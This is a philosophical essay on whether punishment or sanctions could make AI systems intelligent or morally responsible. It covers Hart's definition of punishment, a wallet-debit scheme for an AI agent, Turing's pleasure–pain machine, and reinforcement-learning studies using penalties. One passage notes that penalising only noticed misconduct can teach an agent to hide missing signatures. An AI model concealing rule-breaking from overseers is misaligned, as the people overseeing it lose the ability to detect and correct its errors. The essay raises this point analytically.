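# Whether punishment or sanction could make an artificial system intelligent or morally responsible

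## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

Whether punishment or sanction could make an artificial system intelligent, or morally responsible for what it does, is a question for both the philosophy of artificial intelligence and the theory of punishment. It is partly technical, because engineers train many AI systems with numerical signals that they call rewards and punishments. Alan Turing was already writing about punishment as a way of teaching machines in 1950. The question is also partly legal, because courts and legislatures have to decide who pays when a machine does damage, and some writers want the machine itself to be held liable.

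The dispute has become more practical with the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, under limited supervision. Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of a "responsibility gap", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, because the less people can control what a computer does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. One response is to hold the machine itself responsible. On this view, an AI system lacks real intelligence, or cannot answer for its acts, because it doesn't bear the consequences of what it does, and it would gain what it lacks if it did. Opponents reply that imposing consequences on a thing doesn't show whether it understands or deserves blame.

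### A salary for a machine

The Al Jazeera blog post *كيف نعاقب الذكاء الاصطناعي إذا أخطأ؟* ("How do we punish artificial intelligence if it errs?") describes a concrete design for punishing an AI agent. The design is modelled on the Skinner box, an apparatus for training animals. A rat gets an electric shock when it approaches a red button and food when it approaches a green one, and after enough repetitions it associates red with pain. Developers would first build the agent so that its whole goal is a balance of points, which rises when it does correct work and falls when it errs or breaks rules. They would then give it a digital wallet holding real cryptocurrency and present it to a company as an employee on a monthly salary. When the agent makes a mistake, money would go from the wallet to the company's owner, to compensate him and to punish the agent. When it sells a lot, its balance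 would go up.

The author claims less for this than the title suggests. They say the debits would only simulate a sense of responsibility, and that only humans will have the pleasure of actually feeling responsible. They mention similar trials at their employer but give no results. They also suggest a prison, an isolated test environment in which the agent sorts a database of a billion records. The paper closes by asking whether an AI will ever understand responsibility as a moral value rather than an equation.

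### Signals, sanctions and punishments

In ordinary speech "punishment" could cover several quite different things that might be going on when the owner debits the wallet.

The debit could be a training signal, a number or mark that changes how a system will behave. The author intends the points to work this way. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that behaviour that earned points becomes more likely and behaviour that lost points becomes less likely. This doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule or to disapprove. Whether a debit from the wallet has the same effect depends on how the developers use the balance. If they feed it back into training, or show it to the agent before each new task, the agent's behaviour may change. If they do neither, the debit is recorded but the agent will make the same mistake again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal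 for legal infrastructure for AI agents, similarly objects that a sanction imposed after the event has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next.

The debit could also be a sanction, a loss that someone imposes on someone else for breaking a rule or an expectation. It then matters who bears the loss. The company pays the salary into the wallet and takes the debit out of it. A newspaper article on false AI output, Okaz's *حين يكذب الذكاء الاصطناعي.. من المسؤول؟* ("When AI lies, who is responsible?"), notes that AI systems have no legal personality and no estate of their own that a court could penalise. If so, the money in the wallet always belonged to someone else. If it belonged to the company, the company is compensating itself with its own money. If it belonged to the firm that supplied the agent, the debit is a discount for bad service. The agent loses nothing in either case,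 unless a fall in the number that its developers built it to maximise counts as a loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI systems with property rights would have something to lose, and that the threat of losing it could deter them as it deters people and corporations.

An accidental loss is a consequence in the broad sense of anything that happens to a system because of what it did, whether or not anyone intended it. In February 2026, for example, the autonomous trading bot Lobstar Wilde misread a plea for a small donation on social media and sent the user its entire holding of a joke cryptocurrency, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The loss was not a sanction, let alone a punishment, because nobody imposed it on the bot for breaking a rule.

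Punishment is a much narrower notion. The classical account comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew on work by Antony Flew. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, quotes Hart's five elements, which in plain words require that:

1. the treatment involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant;
2. it answers an offence against legal rules;
3. it falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence;
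4. human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally;
5. an authority imposes and administers it, and that authority comes from the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

The wallet fails on legality, because an employer is not a court and a botched sales order is not a crime. That doesn't rule it out as punishment, since Hart offered his elements only as the "standard or central case", and parents punish their children without any statute. Thomsen accordingly considers looser versions, which require a response to wrongdoing and an authority in the relevant context. An employer has authority at work, so the wallet meets the second requirement. But at least some debits fail the first, because the blog post's author would dock the agent for errors as well as for breaking rules, and an honest error is not a wrong.

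Debiting the agent's wallet only partly meets the intention condition for punishment. Somebody sets up the debit on purpose, but punishers also intend the burden itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains this by contrast with taxes, since a state that could pay for roads without burdening anyone would gladly do so. The debit has two purposes. The owner intends a burden so far as he wants the agent to be worse off, but so far as he only wants his money back, the agent's loss is incidental, like the taxpayer's.

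People normally consider losing pay unpleasant, so the debit might count as a burden on a literal reading of Hart's wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, a prisoner who has grown comfortable in prison. Perhaps the state still punishes him, because prison is typically a burden to those who undergo it. That answer does not carry over to the agent without further argument, because employees typically mind losing pay, while it is in doubt whether AI agents typically mind anything. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that bring about crimes, finds it unclear what punishment would even mean for something without a body. Widening the class of offenders does not help either, since Nayfeld's revision of Hart's definition lets authorities punish any "being" but still requires the consequences to be aversive.

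*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, replies to such doubts by using "want" in a purely behaviourist sense. An agent wants some state of affairs if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring it about. The paper does not claim that agents fear penalties, or that a thwarted goal feels like anything to them. This seems acceptable as far as deterrence goes, since an agent could avoid debits without minding them. But Hart required punishment to be unpleasant, and wanting in this sense does not make the debits unpleasant. Thomsen suggests that real harm should count even where it is not unpleasant, which helps only if a thing without feelings can be harmed.

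The proposal has most difficulty meeting the requirement that there be an offender. Thomsen treats this as a condition of culpability, meaning that the one punished is morally responsible for the wrong, or the punisher supposes so. The wallet was meant to give the agent something like responsibility. Yet on this reading the debit counts as punishment only if somebody already takes the agent to be responsible, and that belief does not make the agent responsible. Punishment might still help to bring responsibility about, as parents hope when they punish a small child slightly earlier than the child deserves. But the fact that an owner "punishes" his agent does not prove that the agent is responsible, because calling the debit punishment already presupposes responsibility.

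In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), Joel Feinberg argued that punishment also expresses condemnation, which separates it from what he called "nonpunitive penalties", such as parking tickets and demotions. *Punishment as Language* describes the message, on such views, as society's condemnation of the crime. A debit from the agent's wallet looks more like a parking ticket, because the owner could put a price on a mistake without disapproving of anything. The owner could add disapproval, say by writing to the agent that it has behaved disgracefully. Whether that would make the debit a punishment depends on whether condemnation needs a listener who can understand it or only a speaker who means it. Without any such disapproval, the debit is a penalty, which may or may not also train the agent.

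### Responsibility, agents and patients

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "punish". To be causally responsible for an outcome is to have brought it about, and in that sense Lobstar Wilde was responsible for the missing coins. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame, which requires more than causing the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share three conditions: the person's action must be causally connected to the outcome, she must be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and she must be able to choose freely. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The machine delivered the doses, but those seeking someone to blame looked to the people who had designed, tested and run it, and found it hard to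 settle on one person.

Legal responsibility is liability under a legal system's rules, and it can fall on a party other than the one that produced the harm. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI-written search summaries. Google had argued that users could check for themselves, but the court regarded the summaries as primarily an expression of the company's business. Such a ruling establishes whom the injured party can sue, but not whether anyone, human or machine, deserves moral blame.

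Moral philosophers also distinguish agents from patients. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to account for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. In the words of Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, agents have responsibilities while patients have rights, because harm to them matters. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients without being agents. Philosophers normally take all agents to be patients as well, though AI might put pressure on that assumption. (The "agent" in "AI agent" comes from software engineering and settles nothing here.)

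The wallet proposal needs the machine to be both a moral agent, so that it can be blamed, and a moral patient, so that it can be made to suffer for its errors. Robert Sparrow links the two by arguing that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished, and so cannot be responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) partly separates them. On its account, a bureaucracy needs its officials to respond to penalties, and their capacity to suffer matters because that responsiveness depends on it in human beings. An AI agent that had learned to avoid debits would seem to respond to penalties without, as far as anyone knows, suffering.

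### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose someone says that consequences would make an AI system intelligent, or responsible. The sentence can express any of four claims:

- Production: bearing consequences would cause the system to develop the capacity.
- Evidence: the system's dealings with consequences show that it has the capacity.
- Necessity: nothing can have the capacity unless it is open to consequences.
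- Constitution: being open to consequences is part of what having the capacity consists in.

Physical fitness is an easy comparison. Exercise produces fitness, a fast run is evidence of it, oxygen is necessary for it, and being able to keep up an effort is part of what it is.

The claims are easy to confuse because some of them entail others. If openness to consequences is part of what responsibility is, then it is also necessary for responsibility. But something can be necessary without being a part, as oxygen is necessary for fitness but is not part of what fitness is. Something can also produce a trait without being necessary for it. Engineers can copy a trained model, so if a year of debits had made one agent prudent, a copy made this morning would be just as prudent without ever having lost a coin. A defender of necessity may answer that the copy inherits its prudence from an agent that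 did lose coins, or that what matters is whether the copy *could* lose them. These are two further claims, and it helps to know which one a given author means.

The claims also need different kinds of support. An experiment can test whether penalties produce a capacity, once people agree on how to measure it. But no experiment on existing systems could show that openness to sanction is necessary for responsibility in any possible being. Showing that requires an argument about what responsibility is. Each claim also has two versions, one about intelligence and one about responsibility. The blog post's author makes a production claim about a simulated sense of responsibility, which is much weaker than most of the other claims.

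### The basic objection

Against all of this stands a short argument:

1. People can impose consequences on anything, including things that understand nothing and bear no moral responsibility.
2. If imposing consequences on a thing were enough for understanding or responsibility, those things would understand or be responsible.
3. So imposing consequences on a thing is not enough for either.

An owner could link a wallet to a vending machine and debit it every time a can gets stuck. The ledger would look exactly like the AI agent's, but the vending machine would understand nothing. A better example for responsibility comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compare artificial agents with dogs. People correct or punish a dog that damages property, and in that sense hold it accountable, but they do not generally hold it morally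 responsible. Unlike the vending machine, the dog feels the punishment and learns from it, so even a punishment that hurts and works is not enough for moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders draw a conclusion more favorable to artificial agents, that they too can be accountable without being responsible. The dog example cannot settle whether punishment produces understanding, since dogs presumably understand a fair amount already.

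A defender can reject the opening premise by arguing that nothing is a consequence *for* a vending machine because nothing matters to it, and only a being with something at stake can bear consequences. This is a reasonable way to use the phrase, but it means the owner of the wallet must show that the debit matters to his agent before he can say that the agent bears consequences, and he cannot show this from the debit alone. A middle option is to use the behaviourist sense of "want", in which a debit matters to the agent if the agent steers away from it. The vending machine is then no longer a counterexample, but the dog still is.

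The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that punishment is sufficient, but it doesn't refute the production, necessity or constitution claims. Penalties might produce understanding in a system with the right architecture even though they do nothing for a vending machine, just as water helps a seed grow but not a stone. The necessity claim is unaffected because showing that penalties can fail to make a system intelligent or responsible doesn't show that a system could become so without them. The constitution claim survives because punishment could be part of what intelligence or responsibility consists in without being all of it. None of this is an argument for any of the three claims.

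If an owner is as likely to debit a system that understands nothing as one that understands a great deal, then the debit is no evidence of which kind it is. The system's response could still be evidence of understanding, for instance if an agent that had lost money over one careless order began to check its invoices too, though nobody had ever docked it for an invoice.

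## Whether reward and punishment can make a machine intelligent

The production claim about intelligence is that bearing consequences would cause a machine to become intelligent. Of the four claims, it is the easiest for engineers to test. "Intelligence" here means competence in solving problems, learning, and coping with new cases. Whether a competent machine also understands what it is doing is a separate question.

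### Turing's pleasure–pain machine

Turing first tried to train a machine by reward and punishment in a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which the philosopher Jack Copeland's edition of *Intelligent Machinery* dates to the summer of 1948. Turing conjectured that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine" that training organises. He thought that, because teaching a child depends largely on rewards and punishments, it should be possible to organise a machine using just two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain. He called his design the P-type machine. Diane Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes it as a Turing machine that starts with an incomplete program, which pain and pleasure signals complete.

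The machine is always in one of N numbered situations. A table, which Turing called the machine's "character", has an entry for each situation, saying what the machine does there and which situation comes next. From situation s the machine can go to only two places: the remainder of 2s on division by N (alternative 0), or the remainder of 2s + 1 (alternative 1), where a remainder of zero counts as N. In some situations a memory switch or a signal from the teacher decides between the two. In the others the choice is open to training, and the entry has one of three statuses:

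- Uncertain: the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, and the pick becomes a tentative entry.
- Tentative: the machine repeats its earlier pick.
- Definite: the machine repeats the pick, and neither pain nor pleasure can alter it any more.

A pain signal turns every tentative entry in the table back to uncertain. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry definite.

Turing illustrated this with a machine of five situations. Its visible acts are just the letters A, B and C.

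| Situation | Visible act | What decides the next step | Alternative 0 leads to | Alternative 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | training | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B (and sets the memory switch to 1) | training | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | training | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A (and sets the memory switch to 0) | the teacher's signal line | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | the memory switch | 5 | 1 |

The machine starts in situation 3 with every trainable entry uncertain. It picks 0 at random and goes to situation 1, where it picks 1 and goes back to 3. Both picks are now tentative, so the machine repeats them and prints BABABAB. Left alone, it would do this forever. At the seventh step the teacher applies pain, which cancels both picks. In situation 1 the machine has to choose again, and it happens to pick 0, which takes it to situation 2 and then 4. The teacher keeps it in situation 4 for a while by setting the signal line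 to 1, then releases it by setting the line to 0. When the machine returns to situation 3, it picks 1 instead of 0, so it no longer repeats the old loop.

The pain signal helped very little, because it didn't identify which of the two picks was the mistake or what to do instead. The machine escaped the loop by a random pick, and there was a one in four chance that the new picks in situations 1 and 3 would both match the old ones and restart the loop. Reward was more dangerous, because if the teacher had given a pleasure signal while the machine was looping, both entries would have become definite and pain could not have undone them.

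Turing then worked on paper with a larger P-type machine, which had about 1,000 situations and an external memory of 2³² binary digits. He succeeded in training it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation within the limits of its memory, given the right program. Each instruction of the trained machine picks out two digits p and q in the memory, writes 1 − pq in a third place, and specifies where to find the next instruction. That single operation is enough because every other logical operation can be built from it.

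The method disappointed Turing. He first ran the machine for a long time under continuous pain, which kept wiping the tentative entries, so the machine kept choosing at random. He watched its acts for some thousands of steps and worked out which situation was which. A similar investigation with less punishment showed him which situations depended on the signal lines, and he then worked out what the finished table ought to contain. He trained the machine in anything like the ordinary sense only after this, letting it wander and applying pain to wrong or irrelevant choices and pleasure to right ones. Turing complained that this was not sufficiently like the way anyone would teach a child. He already had the whole answer before the useful rewards and punishments began, and they served as a slow way of copying it into the table. Proudfoot quotes his later remark that the machine "learnt so slowly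 that it needed a great deal of teaching".

Turing wrote in his 1948 report that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". By discipline he meant the capacity to carry out instructions exactly, and he thought its most extreme form was turning something into a universal machine. He called whatever else intelligence requires "initiative". He thought researchers should also try to train a machine for initiative from the start, but his paper machine was far too laborious for him to find out whether that would work. He was therefore not quite claiming that punishment cannot produce intelligence.

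Much later, Ovi Chris Rouly ran P-type machines on real computers. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes one of his experiments, in which each machine steered a simulated mouse that had to find food by smell. None of the 255 mice in a control group without the learning mechanism survived. Most of the 255 mice with the mechanism also failed. A few did slightly better, and three lasted around 20,000 movements, against a group average of 2,870, before Rouly had to stop them for lack of time. These three had learned to stay near the food and not to explore. Rouly had given the mice a ready-made library of suitable behaviours to choose from. He writes that the P-type seems little more than a "hill-climber", a device that keeps whatever change makes things better. Simulated pain and pleasure therefore produced some competence, but only at a single task and in three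 of the 255 mice.

### How much a pupil can learn from yes and no

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that rewards and punishments can "at best be a part of the teaching process". If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he argued, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and thought the child would be very sore by the end.

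The limit follows from counting the possibilities that yes-or-no signals can separate. One signal can separate at most two, and n signals at most 2ⁿ, so a pupil needs at least log₂ M signals to single out one text among M equally likely texts. If the text has 1,500 characters and the pupil knows nothing about English, each character could equally well be any of the 26 letters or a space, which gives 27¹⁵⁰⁰ possible texts. Each character takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so the pupil needs about 7,100 signals for the whole text. A pupil who knows English well needs far fewer, since hardly anything but a "d" can follow "the boy stoo". If such knowledge reduces the uncertainty to about one bit per character, the pupil needs about 1,500 signals. These figures are minimums because they assume that each signal halves the remaining possibilities.

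Turing said that his limit on how much information rewards and punishments can convey held only "roughly speaking". A mark out of ten, for example, carries more information than a yes or a no. In the P-type machine the teacher can also stay silent, and if silence means something, the timing of a single blow could tell the pupil a good deal. Even with these refinements, a child would still have to work out a poem from a small amount of feedback.

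His remedy was to add what he called "unemotional" channels, such as the signal line that held the small machine in situation 4. He thought a teacher who could send orders through such a channel in some symbolic language would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

The limit applies to how much information the pupil gets from the teacher, not to what the pupil can do afterwards. Suppose a pupil already knows a thousand poems by heart and only needs to find out which one the teacher wants. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough, because they can distinguish between 1,024 (2¹⁰) poems. The pupil can then recite "Casabianca" perfectly, although the same ten answers would not teach a beginner the first line. An onlooker who saw only the lesson and the recital might wrongly conclude that punishment had taught the pupil the poem.

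### What "punishment" means in a training run

Reinforcement learning, the modern descendant of Turing's idea, trains a system on numerical scores for what it does. One widely used family of methods, the policy gradients, works as follows. The system has adjustable parameters θ, which fix the probability π(a) of each possible action a. The system acts and receives a reward r. The training procedure then changes the parameters by

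Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

Here ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α is small and sets the step size. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

A simple example is a task with one step and two possible answers, A (right) and B (wrong), which the system currently gives equally often. One parameter measures the system's preference for A over B. Making A more likely raises this parameter, with a factor of +½, and making B more likely lowers it, with a factor of −½.

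Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0, so the average is ½. If the system answers A, the parameter changes by α(1 − ½)(½), or +α/4. If it answers B, the change is α(0 − ½)(−½), also +α/4. Now suppose A earns 0 and B earns −1, so the average is −½. Answering A gives α(0 + ½)(½), or +α/4, and answering B gives α(−1 + ½)(−½), also +α/4. The system therefore learns the same thing, by the same steps, from "rewards" as from "punishments".

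The effect of a score in this example therefore depends on whether it is above or below an average, not on whether it is positive or negative. The two standard algorithms for training language models to reason, PPO and GRPO, rescale the rewards so that each batch averages zero, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. If a batch has eight answers, of which six are right and earn +1 and two are wrong and earn −1, the average is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5 for each right answer and −1.5 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. With graded scores, an answer that earns seven out of ten in a batch that averages eight becomes less likely, even though no one judged it to be bad.

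The equivalence can fail in a task of variable length, because taking one point off every step changes the best strategy. A system that loses a point per step has reason to finish early, while one that gains a point per step has reason to prolong the task. Even so, the example casts doubt on any argument from the success of reinforcement learning to the importance of suffering consequences. The owner of the AI agent with the digital wallet could replace every debit with a withheld bonus and, with the right baseline, leave the training unchanged, whereas an employee would probably notice the difference between a deduction and a withheld bonus.

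Turing wrote that his definitions of reward and punishment signals "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, observes that one could describe the pain signal in the P-type machine simply as a cancellation instruction without losing anything.

### Whether reward is enough

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended a much bolder version of the production claim. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving an agent's maximisation of reward in its environment. In their example, a squirrel that seeks as much food as possible needs to see, move well, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels. If the environment is rich enough, that single goal calls for all these abilities, so none of them needs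 a separate reward.

This partly answers Turing's limit. The squirrel gets very little information from its meals, but it also sees and smells the forest, and sight and smell are unemotional channels in Turing's sense. The best evidence for the view comes from games. AlphaZero, a program that Silver and colleagues presented in 2018, started from random play, knowing only the rules. It learned from wins, draws and losses against itself and surpassed the strongest existing programs at chess. Each result carries less than two bits of information, but AlphaZero played millions of games, and it could use the exact rules of chess to work out what would follow from any move. The owner of a sales agent has no comparable rules for predicting how customers will respond.

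Silver and Sutton extended the argument to language models in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argued that learning from human writing was reaching its limits, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. They said rewards should come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, and not only from a human judge's opinion of the agent's plan. This is close to the idea that AI must live with the consequences of its acts, though here the consequences are primarily data.

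Critics have attacked the assumption that one number can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues argued in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022) that an agent with several competing goals does better with separate signals. In "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (2021), David Abel and colleagues, among them Precup and Singh, proved that the standard kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express some tasks.

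A fixed reward for each action in each situation cannot capture some tasks. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and pulls a lever left or right in each. Its task is to pull the same way both times, and either direction is acceptable. Let the rewards for left and right be l₁ and r₁ in the first room, and l₂ and r₂ in the second. The matching choices earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, while the mixed choices earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. The two matching totals add up to the same sum as the two mixed totals, so if both matching choices earn the highest possible total, both mixed choices must earn it too, and the reward cannot favour matching. A designer can fix this by letting the reward in the second room depend on what happened in the first, so the proof shows a limit of simple rewards more than of reward in general.

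To my mind a more basic worry is that the hypothesis comes close to being empty.

Any behaviour maximises some reward. A stone, for example, maximises a reward for lying still. The hypothesis in "Reward Is Enough" therefore has content only where the reward is simple and the learner had to acquire the abilities to earn it. The paper's squirrel is a doubtful example, because it did not learn to see by being rewarded with nuts. It inherited most of its equipment from ancestors that survived. Turing compared natural selection to the judgment of an experimenter who tries out one child machine after another. Selection did produce squirrels, but individual squirrels did not learn from starving. "Reward Is Enough" also gives no guarantee of how much experience a learner would need, so the process could take a week or as long as evolution did.

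### Training a language model on its mistakes

Language models make it possible to test penalties separately from rewards. Zhu and colleagues did this with two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem eight times, and a program scored the answers +1 if correct and −1 if incorrect. One version of the training used only the correct answers, making them more likely, and another used only the incorrect answers, making them less likely. The researchers compared the two versions with PPO and GRPO, training methods that use both correct and incorrect answers.

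They measured the results by Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, while Pass@256 shows whether it can find a solution at all. The two can differ widely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256.

Training on penalties alone improved on the original model at every number of attempts tested, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training on rewards alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success rate on a single attempt, but beyond eight attempts the model did worse than before training. The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length. The researchers trained it with that mode off. On the MATH test problems, penalties alone brought it to 94.0% at one attempt and 98.0% at 64,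 compared with 94.5% and 97.8% for the untrained model with thinking mode on. Rewards alone did not improve it, and made it significantly worse on two of the three benchmarks.

At first sight this contradicts the equivalence of reward and punishment. It doesn't, and a small example shows why. Suppose that a model gives a common right answer with probability 0.5, a rarer right answer with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Without a baseline, the policy-gradient formula pushes the model's scores for the three answers in these proportions:

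| What happens | Probability | Common right answer | Rarer right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the common right answer | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Reward for the rarer right answer | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Penalty for the wrong answer | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

When each row is weighted by its probability, rewards alone push the three answers by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16 on average, and penalties alone push them by the same amounts. The individual steps differ, however. Each reward for the common right answer lowers the rarer right answer, and by more than it lowers the wrong one, whereas a penalty for the wrong answer raises both right answers. With rewards alone, if the model happens not to produce the rarer answer for a while, that answer becomes less likely, the model then produces it even less often, and it may never recover. Real training uses only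 a handful of attempts per problem, so these chance losses can add up.

This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found that the variety of the model's answers collapsed quickly under rewards alone but stayed close to that of the original model under penalties alone. They conclude that penalties suppress wrong answers and shift the freed probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, which refines existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviour. They recommend keeping the rewards but giving more weight to the penalties, a mixture that performed better overall than PPO and GRPO.

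The experiment shows that penalties alone can make a model much better at mathematics, but not that they can make a machine intelligent. Penalties work by ruling out wrong answers, which helps only if the model has good answers left. In Turing's terms, one pass through the training set yields 60,000 verdicts, which carry at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. That is too little to hold a mathematical education, which the model got earlier from the text on which its developers first trained it.

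### New abilities or old ones

If so, reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities that a model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with the base models they started from, and found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. As training went on, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. Six popular algorithms performed similarly, and all fell well short of the base models' potential. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, could add new patterns of reasoning. Turing's limit would lead one to expect this, since a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, while a worked solution of 1,500 characters may carry a thousand times as much.

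It is hard to say when an ability is "already there". A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every possible text, so in the strict sense it can already produce nearly every proof. If a solution takes twenty steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, and 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training then makes the model succeed half the time, we could say that it brought out an old ability or that it created a new one. A teacher who marks one exam paper per pupil would say that a pupil who succeeds once in a million attempts cannot do the sum. The production claim, taken as a claim about competence, can therefore be true even if every successful line of reasoning had some small probability before training, but reward and punishment are still not the source of everything the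 model knows.

High values of Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability, because when the answer is a short number, a model with 256 attempts may reach it by luck or through faulty reasoning. The narrowing may be a fault of particular methods, since Zhu and colleagues found it with PPO, GRPO and training on rewards alone, but not with training on penalties alone.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion itself. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in "ProRL" (2025) that much longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. "Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs" (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if it follows a curriculum, usually a planned progression from easier to harder problems.

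The order of problems could matter because a model may need to master easier problems before it can learn from harder ones. If it fails a hard problem in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same mark, and once the training procedure subtracts the average, the model has nothing to learn from. Penalties without a baseline would still discourage those eight answers, but they would not point towards the right one. A model that masters easier problems first may begin to solve the hard one occasionally, and rewards can then reinforce those successes. Turing had hoped to see something similar in his P-type machines. He wanted to teach one to add, then teach it to multiply by repeated addition, reusing its addition routine. He could picture in some detail how this might happen, but with pencil and paper he could not run experiments large enough to see it.

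## Penalties, stakes and understanding

Even if penalties make a system more competent, it may still not understand what it is doing. Understanding here means grasping what something means or why it matters, not just producing the right output. Among people who think consequences would give a machine understanding, some believe that reacting to penalties in the right way is understanding, while others believe that nothing can understand unless it has something to lose.

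### Four responses to a penalty

Suppose a company requires a second signature on every order above €1,000 and takes €50 from its purchasing agent's wallet whenever an order goes out without one. "Reacting to the penalty" could then mean any of four things:

- Being changed by it: after some debits, the agent sends out fewer unsigned orders.
- Predicting it: the agent expects a debit if it sends an unsigned order, and acts on that expectation.
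- Grasping it as a penalty for breaking a rule: the agent can tell the debit from a bank charge of the same size, and can recognise a debit as a mistake when the order did carry two signatures.
- Accepting the rule as justified: the agent sees that a second signature guards against fraud and error, and takes that as a reason to get one even when nobody is checking.

Each response can occur without the next. Turing's P-type machine changed under pain signals without expecting anything. A tourist who has paid two fines on the same tram line may expect a third before she finds out what she is doing wrong. A smuggler knows which rule the customs officers are enforcing but thinks it is a bad rule. A new employee may accept the signature rule as soon as someone explains it to her, so acceptance doesn't require a penalty.

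The debits alone are a poor substitute for that explanation, because penalizing visible misconduct can teach a system to hide it. The debits fall only on unsigned orders that somebody notices, so they fit the rule "get a second signature" and the rule "don't let anyone notice a missing signature" equally well.

An agent that collects signatures only out of habit would keep collecting them after the debits were abolished, so continued collection would not show acceptance. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats and found a way to tell a habit from an action that depends on its expected result.

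### What a rat expects from a lever

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat the pellets and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered anything. They pressed it less than other rats that had been ill at times unconnected with the pellets.

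No pellets came during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to something nasty, and they had never been punished for pressing before. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brought pellets and that the pellets were now disgusting.

A simple calculation shows why a pure habit would not have changed. Let Q be the value that an animal has stored for pressing the lever. After each press, Q moves towards the reward r by α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate. If a pellet is worth 1, Q approaches 1 during training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the poisoning by changing the pellet's worth to −1, but Q stays close to 1 until the animal presses again and finds out what follows. An animal that acts on the consequence instead multiplies the chance that pressing brings a pellet by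 the pellet's current worth. The result is 1 × 1 before the illness and 1 × (−1) afterwards, so the animal has reason to stop at once. *Predictive representations* (2024) calls habitual control model-free and the other kind model-based, because only the latter uses a model of what leads to what.

Rats act both out of habit and with a goal in mind. Adams found that they adjust their responding to the change in the pellets after moderate training, but not after extensive training. This is a problem for the view that understanding grows with the number of consequences a system has borne, since the rats with the most experience of the lever's consequences took the least account of them. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference in terms of memory, with the animal holding a representation of the goal in mind during a goal-directed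 action but not during a habit.

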